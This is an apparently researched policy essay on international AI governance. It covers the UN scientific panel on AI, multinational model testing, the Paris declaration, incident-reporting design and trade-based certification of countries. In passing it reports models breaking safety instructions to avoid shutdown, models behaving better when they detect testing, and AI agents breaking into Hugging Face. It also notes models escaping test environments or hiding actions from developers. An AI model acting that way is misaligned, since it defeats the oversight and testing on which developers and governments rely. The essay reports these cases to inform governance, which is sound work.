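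More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel through an open call that closed in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them for their expertise, with a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but a disclosed conflict does not automatically exclude them, and some members come from the private sector. The members represent 37 nationalities, with two people each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

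The resolution confines the Panel to civilian AI, which is a serious limit. A model that finds software flaws for a bank's defenders can also find them for an army, but a government worried about a rival's military AI will learn nothing about it from the Panel. The members also left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. Funding is limited too, because the UN secretariat has to support the Panel within existing resources, though Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have helped to pay for it. The General Assembly may decide at a 2027 review whether the Panel continues.

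The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Some models recognise when they are being tested, and some have broken safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid being shut down. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%.

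The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but may act too late if they wait for it to become clear. The Panel could not say how much AI has raised the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, but little evidence about how well any of them work, which is also a problem for anyone proposing a new international institution.

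According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures through May. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree move towards the centre and ask for the most evidence on the most contested claims. Governments will find such a report hard to dismiss, but readers who take it for a best estimate may underrate the less certain dangers.

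A reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's job and would politicise its work. The members did write, however, that a UN-based platform would be "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists.

### What governments do with the report

The Panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Two co-chairs write a summary of each session. Governments do not have to reply to the Panel's findings or act on them.

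The national statements in Geneva had little in common. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the statements about a forum to keep AI development from threatening peace or security, and thought commitments were most likely on access to the technology. The EU asked for an independent Panel and timely cross-border information sharing (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). António Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026).

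The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a more demanding task because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The Panel's next annual report should be ready by then, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The understandings would not be binding, but governments would have negotiated them, unlike the Panel's report.

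### Comparison with the climate panel and the AI Safety Report

The Scientific Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with which governments have more than three decades of experience. The Scientific Panel also has a closer rival in the *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned.

| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
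|---|---|---|---|
| **Role of governments in choosing people** | The General Assembly appoints the members from the Secretary-General's list | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's scientific leadership selects them | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser |
| **Who approves the text** | The members | Governments approve the summary line by line | The authors |
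| **Usual interval** | One year, with briefs in between | Six or seven years, with special reports in between | About one year |
| **Policy recommendations** | None | None | None |

The Scientific Panel reports every year, much more often than the IPCC, which works in six-year cycles. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports and more than a thousand times longer over an IPCC cycle, so even a year may be too long to wait. Before the General Assembly settled the rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that each of the Panel's working groups report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. Thematic briefs could partly serve that purpose, but they would still be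 a poor way to warn of incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened in the same month that the Panel published its report.

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken sentences they dislike, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it later. Members of the Scientific Panel instead promise not to take instructions from any government, and the United Nations does not review or approve their findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments trust institutions that respond to their priorities, but scientists earn credibility by presenting evidence that governments may not want to hear. Because AI changes every few months, the delay caused by IPCC-style approval would probably outweigh the commitment gained from governments.

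The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) concentrates on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also examines what AI can do for education, health care and farming. More than 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report and had full discretion over its content. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two as independent confirmation. The Panel mainly adds a wider group of scientists, including Russian and Iranian members, who were willing to put their names to the same findings.

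### Testing the same model in several countries

A review of research can cover only what someone has measured. Governments can fill some of the gaps by testing models themselves, and several do so together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network has no authority over developers, and its members use their own staff and laboratories.

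In a joint exercise, the members choose which models and risks to test, agree on a set of prompts and run them separately. A second AI model and human reviewers then judge whether each answer was safe. In early 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which members put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI judges compared with human reviewers. In a later exercise on AI agents, the members focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores, because the methods were so new.

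If an AI judge misses more unsafe answers in one language than in another, a model can look safer in the first language even if it is equally unsafe in both. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful prompts in both English and Kiswahili. If the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Kiswahili, the measured rates will be 9% and 6%.

Small samples can also make institutes' results differ by chance. Suppose two institutes each try 200 harmful prompts on the same model, and one counts 10 unsafe answers while the other counts 20. The second institute's rate is twice the first's, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if both had used identical methods.

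Translation is another source of error. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A test with mistakes like these would measure the model's response to a different question. The Panel also notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, which makes accurate testing in those languages important. Safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money.

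Joint testing can stop governments from mistaking differences in test methods for differences in risk, but it cannot correct an error that all the institutes share. For example, if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, every institute may get the same wrong result.

A bad test result also triggers no automatic action. The network cannot delay a release, and each government decides under its own law what to do.

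### The Paris declaration

The French government brought leaders and companies together on 9 November 2026 to turn some of this cooperation into promises. Signatories of the resulting declaration, the Paris Call, agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The signatories named the testing network as a way to make results comparable between regions. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools as well as results.

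Models can memorise the answers to public tests, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. Governments could publish their methods and scores in a shared repository and exchange the questions confidentially, but countries outside the exchange would have to trust scores they could not check.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers agreed to independent tests, shutdown mechanisms and disclosure of their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Policymakers agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. All the signatories promised better early warnings and notification of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories promised only to study the idea of a dedicated mechanism for international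 cooperation.

Four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero and the French group SaferAI, signed alongside the six governments and ten companies. Only two of the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, Anthropic and OpenAI, were on the Paris list. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. The US Treasury secretary also attended.

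The Dutch government calls the Paris declaration a "diplomatic statement" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), and such statements do not normally create duties a court can enforce. The French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

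The firmest clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This will matter mainly in countries that have such standards. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Public promises can still have some effect without a treaty. Legislators can copy them into law, and in some countries a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be liable for misleading its customers.

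### How an incident report could reach other states

The signatories in Paris did not settle who would tell whom about an incident. A workable system might have five steps:

1. A developer, an outside tester or a victim notices that a model has done something dangerous, and the developer preserves the logs.
2. The developer informs an authority in its home country within a fixed time. The first report covers only what happened, when, and which outside systems the model reached. A full analysis can follow weeks later.
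3. The authority judges how serious the incident is. If it may have affected people or computers abroad, the authority immediately warns those countries through contact points that they staff day and night.
4. An international secretariat receives the report in a standard form, removes trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and sends the rest to all member states.
5. The secretariat compares the report with earlier ones, asks the home authority for missing facts and publishes what others can learn from it.

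The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster, already works roughly like the third step. States notify the countries at risk either directly or through the IAEA. For AI, comparing reports in the last step could be just as valuable. Google's and Meta's incidents were linked to the same testing firm, and a shared register might have led the firm's other customers to check their tests sooner.

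Reporting deadlines would help only after somebody has noticed a problem. In the Australian case, OpenAI told the government between ten days and six weeks after it noticed the breach. A rule requiring notice within a day would have eliminated most of that delay, but not the weeks before OpenAI noticed, so reporting rules also have to require monitoring.

Existing public databases are no substitute for formal incident reporting. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both track AI incidents, but the OECD's monitor draws on news reports and so misses incidents that companies have kept from journalists. Some developers publish more than the law requires, but a company that writes its own disclosure framework also decides what it covers. OpenAI, for example, has released a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour along with six reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial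 Intelligence*.

### What should count as an incident

Most legal definitions of an AI incident are based on harm. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers loss of control over a model if the loss of control causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside such definitions.

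Definitions of an incident based on harm are clear, but they exclude near misses, which are the most useful warnings. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because they reveal the same faults as crashes and are far more common. For AI, near misses could include a model escaping its test environment, hiding its actions from its developer or entering a system without authorisation. If the definition is too wide, though, developers will submit thousands of trivial reports, since models often misbehave during testing, in many cases because testers are trying to make them do so.

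The World Health Organization (WHO) has a rule for reporting outbreaks that could be adapted for AI incidents. Under its International Health Regulations, a government assesses whether an outbreak has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, may spread to other countries, or may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. A similar rule for AI would have required notification of the breach in Australia, because it was unusual and had already crossed a border, although the known damage was small. If a model broke out of one test environment into another on the same company's computers, the incident might be unusual but threaten no one abroad, in which case the national authority would handle it alone.

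### Why companies and governments may keep quiet

Reporting an incident can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules. A developer may also have a legitimate reason to wait, if publicity would draw attackers to an unrepaired flaw. The companies that look hardest for problems will have the most to report, so a naive reader of the register would mistake them for the most dangerous.

If a company would lose 10 units by disclosing an incident and 30 if a cover-up were exposed, and it cares only about these losses, it will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. Larger fines increase the loss from an exposed cover-up. The whistleblower channels promised in Paris would make exposure more likely, and confidential treatment would reduce the loss from disclosure.

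American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports against them. An AI secretariat could likewise collect reports and leave penalties to national regulators. Confidentiality could not extend to the victim's identity, however, because a government cannot secure a website without knowing which one the agent entered.

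Governments have their own reasons not to report incidents. A report may reveal how capable a leading national company's models are, or expose work for the military or the intelligence services. The government's own testers may have caused the incident. Reporting can also lead other countries to impose restrictions. When South African scientists promptly reported the omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A state that expects other countries to block its developers' products after every report will send fewer reports.

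As a partial remedy, the WHO can act on information from sources other than the government concerned, then ask that government to confirm or deny it. An AI secretariat with the same right could follow up tips from victims, researchers and employees. It would still depend on the government's answer, and it would need inspectors to find out what a determined state or company has hidden.

### Whether agreed facts change what states do

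Critics can point to climate policy as evidence that reports achieve little. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later, and global emissions then rose for decades. The Global Dialogue is in an even weaker position, because its participants do not negotiate binding commitments. Such meetings may also let governments appear to act while the companies continue as before.

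The main reply is that governments have to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules. The European Union said in Geneva that the political debate on AI was outpacing the empirical one, and that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the true value of the Panel's report is how quickly experts from different countries reached a high degree of consensus. Such consensus is useful when the two leading AI powers distrust each other's claims.

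However, agreement on the facts may not lead to agreement on policy. In a United Nations statement (2026), Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," and urged leaders to act together without delay. Kratsios told the Security Council almost the same thing in September but concluded that there should be no global rules.

In the two-state example, better evidence changes a government's choice only if it moves the government's risk estimate past a threshold. Racing improves a state's position by 5 and a disaster worsens it by 40, so a government will stop racing once it believes that racing adds more than 12.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. A report that raised this estimate from 1 point to 10 would be a scientific success but would not change the government's choice. A further rise from 10 to 15 would be enough to stop the race without a treaty. Nobody knows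 how close real governments are to such a threshold, so evidence is worth funding but should not be relied on alone.

Some oversight tasks require more agreement among states before they can begin than others. The September Call suggests that states meet whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, which they can do only if they accept a common way of measuring capability. A duty to warn affected countries requires far less agreement, so governments have no good reason to delay it until the scientific debate is settled.

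They could also make the Panel's work harder to ignore without giving it any power over policy. When the General Assembly reviews the Panel in 2027, it could ask each government to state in writing, within a few months of every annual report, which findings it disputes and what it plans to do about the others.

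## Certifying countries and enforcing standards through trade

A government that only has to answer the Scientific Panel in writing can reply that it disagrees. Under a stricter arrangement, an international body would review whether each government regulates its AI developers properly, and other governments would restrict trade with countries that fail the review. National regulators would police the companies themselves. Ho and colleagues place such reviews between self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, and inspections like those of the IAEA.

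Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out the design in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name for an organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and might later gain binding powers of its own.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development. But he thinks willing countries could build a standards body within months, because a declaration by leaders or ministers would be enough to found one (Trager, 2026).

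### From a shared standard to a trade ban

The members would first agree on minimum standards. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested that every state license frontier models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and would tell the regulator beforehand which data, training methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess the dangers. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. The 10^24 FLOP threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms improve.

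Trager's 2026 article focuses less on licences than on particular dangers. Members could ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could require companies to accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. They could also restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI with little human involvement, to cases where it is strictly supervised and people can stop it.

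Agreement on such rules will be hard to reach. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philippe Metzger, head of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, as saying, "It's much more difficult to reach consensus." A ban on models with serious biological risks would also require a shared way to measure those risks, which governments do not yet have.

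Each member would then write the standards into its own law, in whatever legal form it preferred. A small state might not be able to afford a regulator that understands frontier models. It could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but the state would impose any penalties itself.

Reviewers would then examine the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it. Trager points out that American laws and executive orders are public, so reviewers could learn whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents without visiting California. To check what companies actually do, he would use data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers, and agreements under which leading developers share information directly. The 2023 paper adds an optional register of who owns AI chips and where they are.

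An existing scorecard suggests what reviewers might look for. For rules on AI agents, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives its two highest grades only to countries whose regulators have taken action. A country that only has a policy on agents gets the third of five grades. The scorecard bases its grades for cross-border enforcement on public searches, which can show that a regulator has punished a company but not how many violations the regulator missed.

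The body would certify the countries that passed and list those that failed. Members could refuse AI products and services whose supply chains run through a listed country, and could stop sending it advanced chips, cloud services and the most capable models. Trager's examples include Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan.

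Punishing a violator is usually unpopular, and each state would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and states would have to act together to stop them. But the arrangement is fragile, because if one large market left, others might follow.

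National regulators would examine developers, partly to protect secrets. International staff who examined a leading developer's methods might pass them on, or hackers might steal the files, so the 2023 design keeps most technical information in the developer's home country. Frontier states could join this system more easily than one based on direct inspection, but reviewers would see much less. The design also excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a state could pass its review and still develop dangerous military models in secret.

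### How aviation, shipping and finance do it

Three international bodies already review governments in this way. None of them punishes anybody itself.

| Body | What it reviews | Who acts on a bad result | What the state may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A state's oversight of its airlines and airports | Aviation regulators in other countries | Its airlines' access to foreign airports |
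| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | How a state applies shipping rules | Port authorities in other countries | Its ships' access to foreign ports |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A state's laws against money laundering, and their results | Banks and their regulators | Cheap access to foreign finance |

More than 50 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in Chicago in 1944. Regroup Playbook recounts that the Americans, who led the world in building aircraft, wanted open competition, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never settled that dispute and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on common rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

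ICAO reviews how well each state meets its standards and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if their government's oversight falls short. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the reviews.

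Regroup Playbook draws a different lesson from the Chicago Convention than Trager does. It proposes that a universal body handle safety rules, while bilateral deals and smaller coalitions handle export controls and access to compute. More states might join a body without trade penalties. The two designs could work similarly in practice, since a coalition could make the universal body's reviews a condition for trade, as American regulators do with ICAO's standards.

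In shipping, foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a state with a poor record. Ships from other countries that call at that state's ports also risk costly inspections afterwards, so its trade can suffer even if it has few ships of its own.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the closest model for Trager's latest proposal. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list", and requires members to apply extra checks to transactions involving blacklisted countries. Most of the pressure comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose the partner banks through which it clears dollars, so many banks stop doing business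 in blacklisted countries. FATF can also act quickly, as it did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of 11 September 2001.

### What FATF's lists have achieved

Two studies found that listing has economic effects. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found a smaller effect in data from the SWIFT payments network. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Neither figure is exact, because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. The cost also falls largely on poorer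 countries, many of them African.

Governments have responded by changing their laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. How much of the rise was due to the lists is unknown, and Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

There is good evidence that much of this compliance exists mainly on paper. FATF's own 2022 review of 120 countries found that about half had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% effectively prevented criminals from misusing companies. FATF has tried to correct for this by scoring 11 practical outcomes as well as the text of the law. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes the same weakness in certification generally, where an organisation can earn the certificate without following the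 practice it stands for.

Reviews of AI regulation could have the same weakness. If reviewers only read statutes, as they could in Trager's example of American incident reporting, they might certify many countries whose rules have little effect. They would also need to see test results and enforcement records and interview the regulator's engineers.

### A state that fails its review

An imaginary case, with illustrative figures, shows where the pressure from trade restrictions would fall. A mid-sized state has large data centres and one developer near the frontier, but no chip factories. Its law requires safety tests before release, but reviewers find that the regulator employs four engineers and has never examined a model. They give the state a year to improve. It does little, so the members restrict trade.

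The state has 40,000 advanced chips and had planned to add 40,000 a year. Its existing chips keep working, so nothing changes on the first day. After two years, it has the same 40,000 ageing chips instead of the 120,000 it had expected. This shortfall hurts a developer that wants to train larger models much more than it hurts a company that only runs existing models.

The members can achieve this only if they control finished chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Bans on lithography machines and optical equipment would not affect a state without chip factories, because it does not buy them. They would affect China and, in principle, the United States, but for most countries on the list the members would need American or Taiwanese cooperation.

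The state's developer would next try to rent computing power abroad. To prevent this, members would have to make their cloud companies check who their customers are and who owns them. An American rule of 19 November 2026 sets a similar control on companies based in China and some other countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several sites.

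Foreign customers would also leave the state's data centres, because members would not accept a model trained there. The developer would lose its sales in member countries. If it earns $5 billion a year and 60% of that comes from members, it would lose $3 billion a year. A competent regulator might cost the state $50 million a year. Hiring more engineers for the regulator is therefore worthwhile, unless the government thinks that careful regulation would make it lose something much more valuable, such as a lead in AI.

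The developer might move its training to a certified country instead of waiting for its own government to be certified. That would serve the members' purpose, since a competent regulator would then supervise the work.

The 2023 proposal would ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This would be hard to enforce for ordinary goods. If a carmaker in an uncertified country designed its brakes with a local model, a customs officer couldn't tell by inspecting them. Members would have to demand records of the AI used at every stage of design, which would be expensive to collect and easy to falsify. A ban limited to AI products and services would be much easier to enforce.

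Once the state had fixed the problem, it would ask for a new review. Members could help it make the fixes. After ICAO found serious weaknesses in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials on site, and the country resolved the problem.

### Selling only to those who pass the tests

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose putting pressure on companies instead of their governments. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, which first appeared in a Project Syndicate commentary. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that met common safety requirements, including mandatory pre-release tests and independent audits. They would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities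 and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on a safety agenda and red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

An American developer could meet these conditions even if the US government rejected every international standard. Together the countries have about 2.3 billion people, but they account for a much smaller share of the world's AI spending than of its population. Large markets have changed companies' behaviour before. Trager and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which led Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft to change their privacy policies and influenced regulation in at least 120 countries.

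However, a developer can respond by releasing its model elsewhere first. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month, including $300 million from the coalition, and the tests take two months. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer $2 billion, while delaying it only in the coalition would cost $600 million. The developer would therefore release the model outside the coalition immediately, and most of the world would get it before anyone had finished testing it.

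The coalition could instead refuse any model that its developer had released elsewhere before the tests were complete. If the model would sell for a year, losing the coalition's market would cost the developer $3.6 billion, so it does better to wait for the tests. If a newer model will replace it after six months, the loss is $1.8 billion, and the developer does better to release elsewhere and give up the coalition's market. Fast progress therefore weakens the threat of refusal, because each model sells for less time.

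Tests before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. The audits could help prevent some of these incidents if the coalition required them to cover how a developer trains, tests and uses its models internally.

Policy advisers who met in Ottawa in June doubted that middle powers had enough leverage yet. One said that if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" because Canada lacked the right chips, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A condition on sales is less demanding for companies than a pause, and it relies more on customers than on chips, but a coalition still has to be willing to go without a leading model. If one member drops the condition, its companies get the model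 first and the other members come under pressure to follow.

### A frontier state that refuses

The design is hardest to apply to the United States. *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI* (Lagardien, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If reviewers failed the United States, members would have to give up American models that their companies and cyber defenders use every day. ECFR's *Capability club* estimates that the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, so members could not soon build replacements.

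The American government could also retaliate. When it restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, two of them were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Members have some leverage too, because American AI depends on Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. But South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on American military protection and would hesitate to use that leverage.

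The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a less encouraging precedent than Trager's account suggests. The United States supported it from the start, and banks comply with its standards partly because they need access to dollars. An AI body without the United States would have no comparable leverage over the companies it most needs to reach.

Trager nevertheless thinks that Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. It helps that he would not ask either country to accept foreign inspectors, and that companies dislike having to meet different rules in every market. Regroup Playbook cites an International Chamber of Commerce report warning that the patchwork of national AI standards already raises costs. But the current American administration objects to global governance of AI in principle, and no trading partner has yet tested whether market access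 would change its mind. His prediction is more plausible for a later American government, which could join a body that was already working.

China is more exposed to a ban on chips, if the United States takes part. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that analysts in China privately admit their AI firms would suffer greatly without American chips, whether at home or in data centres elsewhere in Asia. But China can retaliate: in 2025 it threatened to cut off rare-earth elements, and Trump lowered tariffs and sought a truce.

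Countries also have a Chinese-led alternative in WAICO, which has 38 members according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. If WAICO's members began certifying one another, a listed country could trade with them instead, and the world might split into two AI markets with different rules. Members of Trager's body would then have to offer something the other bloc could not, such as better chips or models. Trager does want them to reward compliance as well as punish failure.

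Even if neither frontier power joined, certification could improve regulation among the countries that did, and it would prepare reviewers for when one of the two decides to join. It would not slow the race between the two powers. As the two-state example showed, a penalty deters a state from racing only if the state would lose more from it than it would gain by racing, and a coalition of middle powers probably cannot impose a penalty that large on the United States.

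### Open models and third countries

A border check cannot stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Members could forbid their cloud companies to host an uncertified model and their businesses to sell products built on it. That would keep the model out of most large companies, but a criminal, or a researcher with a few good chips, could still run it at home. The standards would therefore have to require each member to test its developers' open models before release, though developers in a listed country would face no such requirement.

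Open models also weaken the threat to withhold the best closed ones. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* recommends that middle powers prepare to switch to open-weight models if the United States restricts access to its frontier models or chips. A country that the IAIO had listed could do the same, losing some months of progress by current estimates of how far open models lag. It would still need chips to run those models at scale, so restricting hardware would be more effective than restricting models.

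But smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres have shown that hardware controls can be evaded through third countries. According to Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, the United States had deliberately let Chinese developers use offshore data centres, partly because this drew business away from Chinese chip factories. Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to these data centres through airports in Southeast Asia.

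The new American rule treats this as evasion. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and that the rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States.

Members of an AI body could adopt the same principle and fail any state that let chips pass through to a listed state. They could also copy the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups, under which members agree not to supply a buyer that another member has refused. Both measures need shared records of sales and refusals, and enough customs officers and auditors to check them.

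The American list also shows how the two kinds of trade pressure may conflict. Singapore signed the September Call, and LaForge and Orr want Brazil in their coalition. Both countries now depend on American licences for the chips they would need to test frontier models themselves, so either might hesitate to close its market to an American developer.

### Whether trade law allows it

Trager and colleagues think international trade law would probably permit the restrictions, if it applies to AI at all. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. Other exceptions cover essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

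When a government defends a restriction as necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much the measure contributes to that aim, and how severely it limits trade. They also ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is an important aim, but a government would find it harder to show that its restriction works, particularly if companies could download a similar model for free.

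A dispute over shrimp is the nearest precedent for certifying countries. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, and had turned away shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods because the country of origin was not certified. The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and tried in good faith to negotiate an agreement with the countries affected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

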